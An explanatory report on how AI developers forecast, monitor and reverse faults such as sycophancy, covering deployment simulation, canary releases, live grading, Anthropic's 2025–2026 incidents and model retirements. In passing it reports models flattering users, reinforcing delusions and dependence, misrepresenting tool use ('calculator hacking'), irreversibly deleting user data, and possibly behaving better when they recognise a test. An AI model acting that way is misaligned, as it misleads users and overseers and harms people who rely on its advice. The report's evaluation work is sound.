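1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything afterwards, including the current model's reply.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers settle the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and a grader model marks every reply. The share of replies with a given fault becomes the forecast for that fault.
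5. If the company releases the model, it applies the same instructions to real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

This is close to shadow testing, but it uses past conversations, so the company can repeat the test with several candidates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. Automated software first removed identifying information. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may be more likely to use a temporary chat or withhold their data when discussing something private, so the sample could contain too few of the personal conversations in which flattery matters most.

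Models rarely mistake real conversations for tests, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both the real and the simulated ones as evaluations. It recognised almost every example from the traditional tests, often from clues such as exam-style wording. The comparison didn't include a sycophancy test, and a short question about antibiotics may be harder to recognise as a test than an exam problem.

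### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 6.7.

A company deciding whether to launch a model may mainly want to know whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method, Challenging Prompts, used real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with Deployment Simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and harassment. When the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

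Three of the older method's six misses involved extremist content. Every model had scored zero on those prompts, so the method predicted no change. Without these three cases, Deployment Simulation would still lead, but only with nine correct predictions out of ten to the older method's seven.

The simulation did not beat an even simpler method, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast p against the number of bad replies K in a sample of N real replies:

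loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Deployment Simulation had the lower (better) loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was no better (p = 0.66).

Two common faults had a large effect on that average. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would present invented facts as true in 127 of every 100,000 replies, down from 268 for the previous model, but the actual figure rose to 322. Its forecast for false statements about tools was 198, close to the actual figure of 207, which was roughly triple the previous model's 65.

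The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Developers can't use this pattern directly because they don't know before release which rates will change. Still, a forecast of no change can never warn them about a new model, so the simulation may be worth having even if its average error is no smaller.

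The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again with conversations from its own release. The users and conversations now came from the right period, so the remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed it.

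The researchers deserve credit for registering their forecasts publicly, but the timing weakens the result. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. They filed a second set, from an improved simulation, on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the real rates. They corrected two errors in the comparison data after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts predated the launch, and they did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

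Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between models. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt. The researchers conclude that using the most recent conversations may be better than collecting a larger sample over several months.

#### Faults that are too rare to forecast

OpenAI says that its experiments couldn't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends. If each received only one reply a week, a fault at that rate would affect about 4,500 people each week.

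The limit for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour was higher. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new fault that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. A fault had to occur about once in 35,000 replies to be reasonably certain of appearing that often. The audit found calculator hacking when the researchers applied it to data from before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced the fault. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common.

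Companies still need tests aimed at rare and severe harm, because a random sample of conversations may contain none in which someone is being encouraged to stop taking medication. A tester can write a hundred such conversations in a day.

### Would it have caught sycophancy?

Sycophancy is not among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The two most closely related are "Mental Health", in which a model reinforces or escalates delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "Emotional Reliance", in which it encourages a harmful dependence on itself. The results for GPT-5.4 were poor for both:

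| Cases per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental Health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Encouragement of dependence became about two and a half times as common, and reinforcement of delusions rose by about half, although the forecasts had been for slightly lower rates than the previous model's. The 92% figure doesn't cover these cases because the researchers had no comparable Challenging Prompts results for them.

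OpenAI could add sycophancy to the list by writing instructions for another grader. Measuring it would probably take far fewer conversations than measuring rarer faults. If 5% of replies were sycophantic, a sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

The grader would have to decide whether each instance of agreement was justified, which is hard in ordinary conversation. One solution is to combine the simulation with the comparison used in the antibiotics test. The company could take a real message, remove the user's opinion but keep the facts, and have the candidate answer both versions. Comparing the answers would show whether the model approves of a plan only when the user is excited about it.

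### Flattery that builds over a conversation

Deployment Simulation replaces only one reply in a conversation, and the current model wrote all the replies before it. The method could therefore miss that a candidate model gradually leads people into delusion or dependence.

Suppose a chatbot's current model gives 20 replies in a conversation. Each reply has a 1% chance of endorsing the user's grandiose idea until one does. After that, the chance rises to 50% per reply, because the model tends to continue what it has already written and the user has become more insistent. On average, about 5.4% of the model's replies endorse the idea.

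The candidate has a 3% chance per reply of giving in for the first time, three times that of the more cautious model, but otherwise behaves the same way. Its true rate of giving in would be about 14.3%. The simulation would forecast only 7.2%, because it puts the candidate into conversations where the more cautious model has mostly not given in.

| | Share of replies that endorse the idea |
|---|---|
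| Current model | 5.4% |
| Candidate, as simulated | 7.2% |
| Candidate, after release | 14.3% |

The error can also go the other way. If the current model flatters users more than the candidate does, the candidate continues conversations already full of praise and may look worse than it would in new ones. That part of the simulation is still realistic, since people often continue old conversations after a company changes the model.

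Williams and colleagues write that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is some evidence against the worry, but sycophancy was not one of the faults they tracked. The unexpected rise in emotional reliance might have come from conversations that GPT-5.4 itself steered towards dependence, or equally from the technical differences that caused the largest errors elsewhere.

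To test for flattery that builds over a conversation, a company could have one language model play the user while the candidate model writes every reply. The simulated user might be a bookkeeper who starts with a vague wish to change careers, grows more excited each time the candidate encourages her, and finally asks for a resignation letter. A grader would score every reply, so the developers could see whether the candidate's judgement deteriorated between the second message and the twentieth. But a simulated user may be easier or harder to influence than a real one.

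Simulation is also harder when a chatbot uses tools. A candidate that could send real emails during a test might cause the harm the company was trying to predict. For OpenAI's coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then asked a model to pick the real session from a pair. At first, the judging model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to online services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what would be expected from guessing.

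### Letting outsiders run the test

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The users received free access to the models and agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had three versions of GPT-5 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. This is better than chance but too unreliable to be the only basis for approving or rejecting a release.

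For some faults, OpenAI's graders also read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without this reasoning, the average error for those faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. The loss might matter less for a sycophancy grader, because readers can often recognise unearned praise in the answer itself.

WildChat's age is a more serious problem for testing sycophancy, because its collection ended in 2024 and it probably contains too few of the requests for personal advice that have since become more common. Outsiders could still use it to run the same sycophancy test on models from different companies, whereas each company's private records cover only its own users.

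### Expert testers as a measuring instrument

Automated tests check only for problems that developers have thought of in advance. Experts who talk to the model can notice others, as OpenAI's testers did in April 2025.

Benchmarks often miss problems with tone. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, its release notes described tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". Thirteen days later, the company changed the model to use fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…". A person would notice these after a few conversations, but a test of factual accuracy wouldn't detect them. Teasers might even increase the number of messages per user, since they invite the user to ask for more.

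Testing a model for flattery is easier than predicting which changes users will like, which experts often get wrong. Testers only have to describe what the model does, and their description can be useful even if they cannot predict the A/B test result.

#### Making their judgement repeatable

An expert's impression is stronger evidence if other people can check it. A company could start by having each tester compare the old and new models without knowing which is which. The testers should use some of the same prompts and record their judgements before discussing them, so that one confident colleague doesn't influence everyone else.

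A small group of testers is enough to confirm an obvious difference between two models. Suppose 12 testers each decide which of two unlabelled models is more flattering, and ten choose the new one. If all 12 were guessing, ten or more would choose it only about 2% of the time. Such a result would have given OpenAI's managers firmer evidence in April 2025 than a sense that the model felt slightly off.

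The company should also check whether testers mean the same thing by flattery. Suppose two of them each mark 20 out of 100 replies as flattering, and they give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. This sounds like good agreement, but they would agree on about 68 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.375 suggests that the testers need clearer definitions or more examples before the company relies on their counts.

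The company can keep a record of testers' warnings and what happened after each release, so that managers don't have to guess how seriously to take the next warning. If three-quarters of past warnings about tone proved correct, a new one would justify delaying the release.

OpenAI has used more structured human testing. Before releasing o3-pro in June 2025, it had reviewers compare the model with o3 on five kinds of task. According to OpenAI, the reviewers preferred o3-pro in all five and rated it higher for clarity, comprehensiveness, accuracy and instruction-following. None of those four ratings directly measures flattery. If a company replaces open-ended testing with a form, reviewers can't report faults that the form doesn't cover.

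#### How experts go wrong

Expert testers can miss rare faults. If ten testers have 50 conversations each, they are almost certain to encounter a fault that appears in one conversation in 100, but have only about a 5% chance of encountering one that appears in one in 10,000. They can improve their odds by choosing conversations in which they expect trouble, but then their results don't show how often ordinary users will encounter the fault.

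Testers get used to the models they test. A tester who has spent a year with flattering versions may find the next flattering version normal, so it helps to include an old version or a new tester in the comparison. A tester who talks to the model for only an hour also can't tell how it will respond to a lonely person after three months of use.

Testers can enjoy a model's flattery and fail to notice it, for example when they ask for an opinion on their own favourite project. They are more likely to notice it if they submit work they know to be poor, or describe a plan they do not want to carry out.

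### Less flattery and more errors

A company that changes a model in response to a sycophancy test can make the model worse in other ways. OpenAI's 29 October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, intended to make answers shorter and less flattering, shows why developers have to rerun their other tests after correcting a fault. Infobae (2026) reports that the update went to people on the free plan, those on the low-cost Go plan and those who used ChatGPT without an account. Subscribers to the more expensive plans received it only as a substitute after using up their GPT-6 allowance.

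Besides making more factual errors than the 7 October version, the updated model scored lower on every health test for which Infobae gives results:

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

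The model's score fell most on the hardest health questions, by about a sixth. On MentalHealthBench, the score fell three points, and the new version's score had a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's score was equally uncertain, the fall is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

The answers were 12% shorter, which may explain part of the decline because it left less room for warnings and exceptions. But OpenAI adjusted the main HealthBench score for length, and that score fell too. Brevity is an even less obvious explanation for the factual errors, since shorter answers usually make fewer claims that could be wrong.

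OpenAI changed both length and tone in the same update, and the training may have affected accuracy in some other way, so these results don't show that a less flattering model has to be less accurate. To separate the causes, the company could train one version only to be brief and another only to flatter less, then give both the same tests.

The update still made fewer errors than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which was a considerable improvement over GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI had found that Luna's answers to financial, medical and legal questions were about 62% less likely to contain a factual error. The October update therefore gave up some of a recent gain, but free users still saw fewer errors than they had in the summer.

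Whether the update passes depends on the comparison. If OpenAI had allowed a drop of no more than two points from the previous version on any health test, the update would have failed on three of the five, but it would have passed if the only requirement had been fewer factual errors than the August model. A company that chooses its comparison after seeing the results can justify either decision, so it needs to set the limits beforehand.

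Offline evaluation also needs to measure the benefit of an update, for which OpenAI's release note gave no comparative results. Many people would accept a loss of two points on health questions if the share of harmful plans that the model endorsed had fallen from 30% to 10%, but few would if it had fallen only to 28%.

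## Canary releases, monitoring and rollback

Some faults in a new version appear only when real people use it, however carefully the company has tested it. A canary release limits how many people such a fault reaches, and a rollback limits how long it lasts. Engineers developed both methods for ordinary software, where a broken release usually causes errors or delays. Sycophancy causes neither, so the company has to check for it separately.

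### How a canary release works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, describes the method as a short trial of a change on part of a service. For a chatbot, it works like this:

1. The company gives the new version to a small share of users, the canary group. Everyone else keeps the old version and serves as the control group.
2. Both versions run side by side, at the same times of day and under the same conditions.
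3. For a set time, software compares the groups on measures that the company chose beforehand, such as failed requests and response times.
4. The company widens the release, holds it at its current size while engineers investigate, or withdraws it.

If the company instead replaced the old version for everyone on a Monday, it could compare the new version only with the old version's results from the weekend before, and people use chatbots differently on weekends.

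Engineers also need separate figures for each version. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the failure rate for the whole service rises by one percentage point, which could be mistaken for noise.

Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen measures at most, all closely tied to problems that users would notice. If the limits on these measures are too strict, false alarms multiply and engineers start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Google also advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping trials can contaminate each other's results. This is difficult for an AI company whose teams change the weights, the system prompt and the serving software on separate schedules.

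A chatbot company should also keep each user on one version for a whole conversation. Otherwise the old model might continue a conversation that the new one began and copy its flattering tone, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are.

### A schedule in four stages

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot each day and receive five replies each. An ordinary release schedule might look like this (the limits are illustrative):

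| Share of users | Minimum wait | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | Withdraw if requests fail at more than twice the old version's rate, or if more than 1 reply in 10,000 contains garbled text |
| 5% | 2 days | Withdraw if replies take over 10% longer at the busiest time of day |
| 25% | 7 days | Hold if the data can't rule out that a guardrail metric, such as reported wrong answers, has worsened by more than its margin |
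| 100% | 14 days with the old version ready | Roll back if the new version crosses any earlier limit |

The first stage is large enough to reveal a serious technical fault within about ten minutes. The canary group receives about 3,500 replies in that time, so if one request in 1,000 normally fails, the company would expect three or four failures. A version that failed five times as often would produce about 17, and the company could withdraw it before most of the group noticed anything.

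The wait is still a full day because many performance faults appear only under heavy load. The week at 25% covers both weekdays and a weekend. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a guide to the company's testing product, describes a similar sequence. The first stage lasts a few hours to a day and can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes, but it includes too few users for subtler comparisons. Later stages cover 10%, 50% and 100% of users.

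On this schedule, the new version takes ten days to reach everyone, and customers may not want to wait. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first in September 2026, and compensated paying ChatGPT users for each day they went without it, according to Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*. Sam Altman apologised for a "messy rollout". A company under such pressure will be tempted to shorten the waits, especially if the early figures look good.

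### Why a flattering version passes

A sycophantic version could pass every stage of this schedule and reach everyone after ten days. Users might even report fewer wrong answers, because people are less likely to question an answer that agrees with them.

Standard canary tools would not help catch a flattering model. *Best practices for configuring canary*, part of the manual for the widely used release tool Spinnaker, recommends watching response times, errors and saturation (how close the machines are to full capacity). Spinnaker scores each canary out of 100, and a flattering model could score 100 on these measures, above the 95 that the manual suggests as an initial pass mark.

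Canary releases miss many faults in conventional software too. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate by the navigation service Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a good result for a simple precaution, but most incidents still require other safeguards.

### Grading live conversations

To catch flattery, the company could have a grader model score a random sample of conversations from each version, using much the same instructions as in its offline tests. The grader can see whether the new version's flattery builds up over a live conversation, because that version wrote every reply, whereas replaying an old conversation replaces only the final one.

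Detecting a rise in sycophancy doesn't take much data. Suppose graders find sycophancy in 5% of the old version's conversations and 8% of the new version's. With 2,000 conversations from each, the company would have about a 97% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The canary group would provide that many within an hour or so, so the company could catch a fairly large rise on the first day, at the 1% stage, if it had arranged to look for one.

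Sensitive topics need separate figures. Suppose that 1% of conversations involve a personal crisis, and that the old version endorses a harmful plan in 2% of them and the new version in 4%. Across all conversations, the rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points. The company would need about 1,140 crisis conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each user has one conversation a day, the 1% stage would supply enough in a little over a day.

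Those 1,140 conversations are with people in distress. The new version would endorse a harmful plan in about 46 of them, twice as many as the old version would. Live monitoring therefore can't replace offline tests of the same behaviour.

Complaints can reveal faults that no grader was told to look for, but they are little use in the early stages of a rollout. Suppose the whole service normally gets 200 complaints a week about flattery. A test group of 1% of users would normally send about two, and nobody could conclude much if it sent four. A group of 25% would normally send 50, so 100 would be a clear warning. For this comparison, the company has to record which version wrote each answer people complain about.

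Complaints can lead to quick fixes when a problem irritates users, but users have less to complain about when a model flatters them. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, staff spent 24 hours reading feedback, studying usage and talking to users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. They found that the most expensive settings were too easy to select and that familiar parts of the app had become hard to find, and they began changing the defaults.

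#### The cost to privacy

Users may confide in a chatbot because they assume nobody else will read the conversation. In automated grading, a company's software reads some of these conversations for a purpose the users didn't choose. Producing separate figures for sensitive topics is more intrusive, because the software has to identify users who seem suicidal or delusional.

The company can reduce the intrusion by removing names, grading only a small sample, deleting the text afterwards, and showing staff only the totals. Sampling works well for common faults, but the software has to search far more widely to find rare ones. To find 1,000 people in a group that makes up 0.07% of users, it would have to examine the conversations of about 1.4 million users.

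If staff can't read any of the conversations, they can't check whether the grader is right. As a compromise, they could read only conversations that users have reported or agreed to share, but those may differ from the rest, since users who are happy with a delusion are unlikely to report the conversation.

### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of faults that reached its users. Some of the six changes they describe took weeks to reverse.

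| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Most likely next word sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5); 12 September (Opus 3) | About 10; about 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
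| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

#### The faults of August 2025

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was spread between servers raised the share of misdirected requests from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

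The third fault affected how the software chose each word. It used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates, and a bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this bug. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause of the related problem, and the removal exposed the bug.

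Anthropic said its evaluations were too noisy to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a hypothetical fault affected 0.8% of requests and raised their failure rate from 10% to 30%, the overall failure rate would rise only from 10% to 10.16%. A developer would need to grade about 556,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

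In its account, Anthropic doesn't report what it saw in its canary groups. Users began complaining in early August, and the company began investigating late that month. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and staff had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

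The company said it had developed evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and that it would run quality checks continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

#### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

All three changes to Claude Code were meant to make it faster or less wordy. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it accepted the trade-off. A canary release judged on response times would have passed. But users said Claude seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.

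The second change was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had made its edits. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

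This bug made the system keep processing text that it would normally have held in temporary storage, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A canary that tracked how often each version reused stored text might have caught the bug.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. The company said it would give its automated reviewer this wider context and have more of its staff use the same build of Claude Code as the public. It said users who reported problems or posted reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

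These faults annoyed people, and many complained, yet two of the faults lasted a month or more. A fault that pleases people could last longer. The public noticed the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, but only because it was so crude.

### Planning a rollback

To reverse a bad release quickly, a company must already have a complete earlier version, including the model weights and the system prompt, safety filters and serving software that worked with them. That version also has to be acceptable by current standards. If it flatters users almost as much as the new one, restoring it will make little difference.

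To roll back a release, the company needs enough machines to run the old version. Blue/green deployment, a method Google describes, keeps two full copies of a service. Engineers can reverse a release by redirecting traffic, but they need twice the capacity. Reversing a staged rollout takes less spare capacity. While 25% of users have the new version, the old one is still serving the other 75%, so the old one needs only a third more capacity to take everyone back. The risky moment comes after the release reaches 100%, when the company wants to reuse the old version's machines. In the schedule above, it would wait two weeks before doing so.

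Before the release, the company should write down what would trigger a rollback. It might roll back if graders find sycophancy in more than 8% of the new version's conversations, or if the rate is at least two percentage points higher than the old version's. Google recommends fixed limits as well as comparisons because a fault can affect the canary and control groups together. For example, a faulty update to the chatbot's memory might make both versions more flattering. The company could keep comparing the versions after the full release by leaving 1% of users on the old one.

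The plan should also name a person who can start the rollback at any hour, without first proving what caused the fault. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the word-choice bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. That was sensible, since finding the cause can take weeks and restoring an old setting usually takes little effort.

Finally, users need to know what happened. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, recorded a notice of 9 September that gave the dates of two faults and prematurely listed both as resolved. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log of its public messages about the incident, shows that the company added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later. The fix for misdirected requests did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

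People mainly want to know that the service works again after an outage, but after a sycophantic release they also need to know which advice to reconsider. The company could mark conversations with the faulty version and suggest that users ask their important questions again.

### Editing the prompt or restoring the weights

Editing the system prompt is the fastest way to respond when a model flatters users. A company can add an instruction within hours, without extra machines. OpenAI did this in April 2025 before it restored an earlier model.

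An instruction in the system prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. It may stop the model from calling every idea brilliant but do less to reduce subtler forms of agreement, and its influence may weaken as a conversation grows longer. It also doesn't reach software developers who use the model with their own system prompts. A hurried edit can also cause new faults, and even weeks of testing didn't reveal the problems caused by Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code.

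Restoring the old weights removes every fault the new weights caused, including those nobody has found yet. It takes longer and also removes the update's improvements, so if the update fixed a dangerous answer about medicines, that answer may come back.

A company could instead train a corrected model, but users would keep the faulty version until the new one was ready. For most serious faults, it makes sense to edit the prompt at once, restore the earlier weights as soon as machines are available, and prepare the corrected model without a deadline.

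### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only the answers users receive afterward. If a chatbot persuaded a bookkeeper to resign, restoring the old model won't give her the job back. A rollback also doesn't undo actions the model has already taken for users. The Decoder described two reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had irreversibly deleted people's data.

The faulty version may also have stored memories. If it recorded that the bookkeeper is a gifted potter who needs encouragement, the restored model will read that note and may encourage her too. The company could delete every memory from the affected dates, but that would also delete useful facts, such as a user's allergy. A better option is to have a grader look for memories that contain praise or doubtful beliefs, then ask users whether to keep them. Old conversations cause the same problem. If a user reopens one, the restored model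 will continue from the earlier flattery.

User feedback from the faulty version can affect future models. Suppose the company trains its next reward model on 90 days of thumbs-up clicks, and the faulty version, which flattered users, was live for four of those days. If it attracted clicks at twice the usual rate, it would supply about 8.5% of the data. Those clicks would teach the reward model to prefer the answers that the company had just withdrawn. Engineers can easily exclude them if they recorded which version wrote each answer. Otherwise, they can only filter clicks by date, which is less precise.

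Users also change during a rollout, so someone who has spent a month with a flattering chatbot may find the restored version cold and rate it poorly, and the company could mistake those ratings for evidence that the rollback was wrong. People are more likely to become attached to a version the longer it stays in use, so stopping a bad rollout early limits this harm as well as the number of people exposed.

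### Dated versions for developers

Software developers often build products on a company's model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. An unannounced update to the model could break these products. For example, a developer might have written a program that accepts only one-word answers, and the new version might add a friendly sentence.

Many AI companies offer dated model names that each refer to one fixed set of weights, alongside a general name that refers to the current version. A developer can pin a product to a dated version, test the next one on their own tasks, and switch when ready. In effect, each developer runs their own staged rollout and can reverse it independently.

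Pinning a model version doesn't stop the company from changing the serving software. Faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded answers for API customers whose chosen model had not changed. Pinning also preserves a model's flaws. GPT-4o remained available through the API after it left ChatGPT, so a developer could keep offering it to the public.

Dated versions eventually expire too. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI promises API customers advance notice of future retirements. According to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large organisations that use ChatGPT can switch on some older models for a transition period. Individual ChatGPT users have no comparable way to keep a version they like.

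### Retiring GPT-4o and GPT-5.6

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, before most people could have grown used to it. Removing GPT-4o itself took much longer. The company tried in August 2025, gave in to protests, and retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after admitting that GPT-4o had been too sycophantic.

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that later models had a better personality, more support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This plan was better than the abrupt removal the previous August because people had two weeks' notice and could recover some of the tone they liked. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

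The 0.1% figure is weak evidence that few people wanted the model. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* quotes the objection that GPT-4o was no longer the default and that only paying users could select it. If 5% of users paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Defaults also strongly affect what people use. Most Claude Code users kept the lower default reasoning effort even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it.

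In a service with 100 million daily users, even 0.1% would be 100,000 people, probably including the most attached users. OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some people, but its announcement did not mention sycophancy or harm. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. If safety was part of the reason for retiring the model, saying so would have given attached users a reason to reconsider how they had used it.

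OpenAI has since announced that GPT-5.6 Sol will leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the new default. OpenAI began releasing the older model there on 9 July, so it will have been available for five and a half months, and its retrained version will have been in the ordinary chat window for even less time. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans considered the replacement inferior and that users were calling the change "painful".

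Users object to losing a model's practical strengths as well as a friendly companion. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026), hundreds of posts asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 Sol. Some users said that GPT-6 condensed their writing too much and lost nuances, while others found the older model more reliable for cybersecurity work.

OpenAI could test these claims before December by giving both models the same documents and asking reviewers to mark any important points missing from each version, without telling them which model wrote it. If the users are right, OpenAI should fix the new model or keep the old one longer. If the reviewers find nothing missing, people may just need time to get used to a different style.

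## Who can stop a launch when the numbers look good

Suppose an AI company has a new version of its chatbot that corrects some dangerous mistakes about medicines. The version does well in offline tests and wins its A/B test. Three of the eight staff who tried it say it seems too eager to please, but no metric supports them. OpenAI faced much the same choice in April 2025 and launched its update.

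When testers object to a launch despite good metrics, the company could follow the metrics, let the testers veto the launch, or run a targeted test before a fixed deadline.

### Three rules for the same update

If metrics alone decide, a company launches any update that scores well. This rule is quick, and developers know in advance what an update has to achieve. It also prevents a senior employee from blocking months of work because she dislikes the model's tone. But the company can't stop a launch over a fault that its metrics miss, and flattery may even raise the scores. Adding a sycophancy metric would help with sycophancy, but not with faults that nobody has thought to measure.

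If the testers have a veto and use it, the company holds the update back until its next planned release, say six weeks later. If they were wrong to block it, users keep getting the old mistakes about medicines during that time. Suppose the chatbot gives 50 million replies a day, and the update would prevent one dangerous mistake in every 100,000 replies. Over the six weeks, users would then get 21,000 dangerous answers that the update would have prevented.

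Under the third rule, the company postpones the launch for a week and asks the testers to express their unease as something it can check. For example, they might give both versions a hundred bad plans and count how many each one endorses. The company sets the limit before anyone sees the results. Even if the testers were wrong, the week's delay exposes users to 3,500 dangerous answers.

In the invented figures used earlier for OpenAI's decision, testers who object to a version that has won its A/B test are right about 32% of the time. Out of 100 disputed updates, 32 would therefore be badly sycophantic and 68 would be sound. Suppose the targeted test catches 90% of the sycophantic versions and wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones:

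| Rule | Sycophantic versions launched | Sound updates delayed one week | Sound updates delayed six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics decide | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Testers have a veto | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| An objection triggers a one-week test | About 3 | About 61 | About 7 |

The best rule depends on how much harm a sycophantic release does. Let H be that harm, measured in weeks of delay to a sound update. The average cost of each disputed update is then:

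Metrics decide: 0.32H

Veto: 0.68 × 6 = 4.08

Targeted test: 0.032H + 0.612 × 1 + 0.068 × 6 = 0.032H + 1.02

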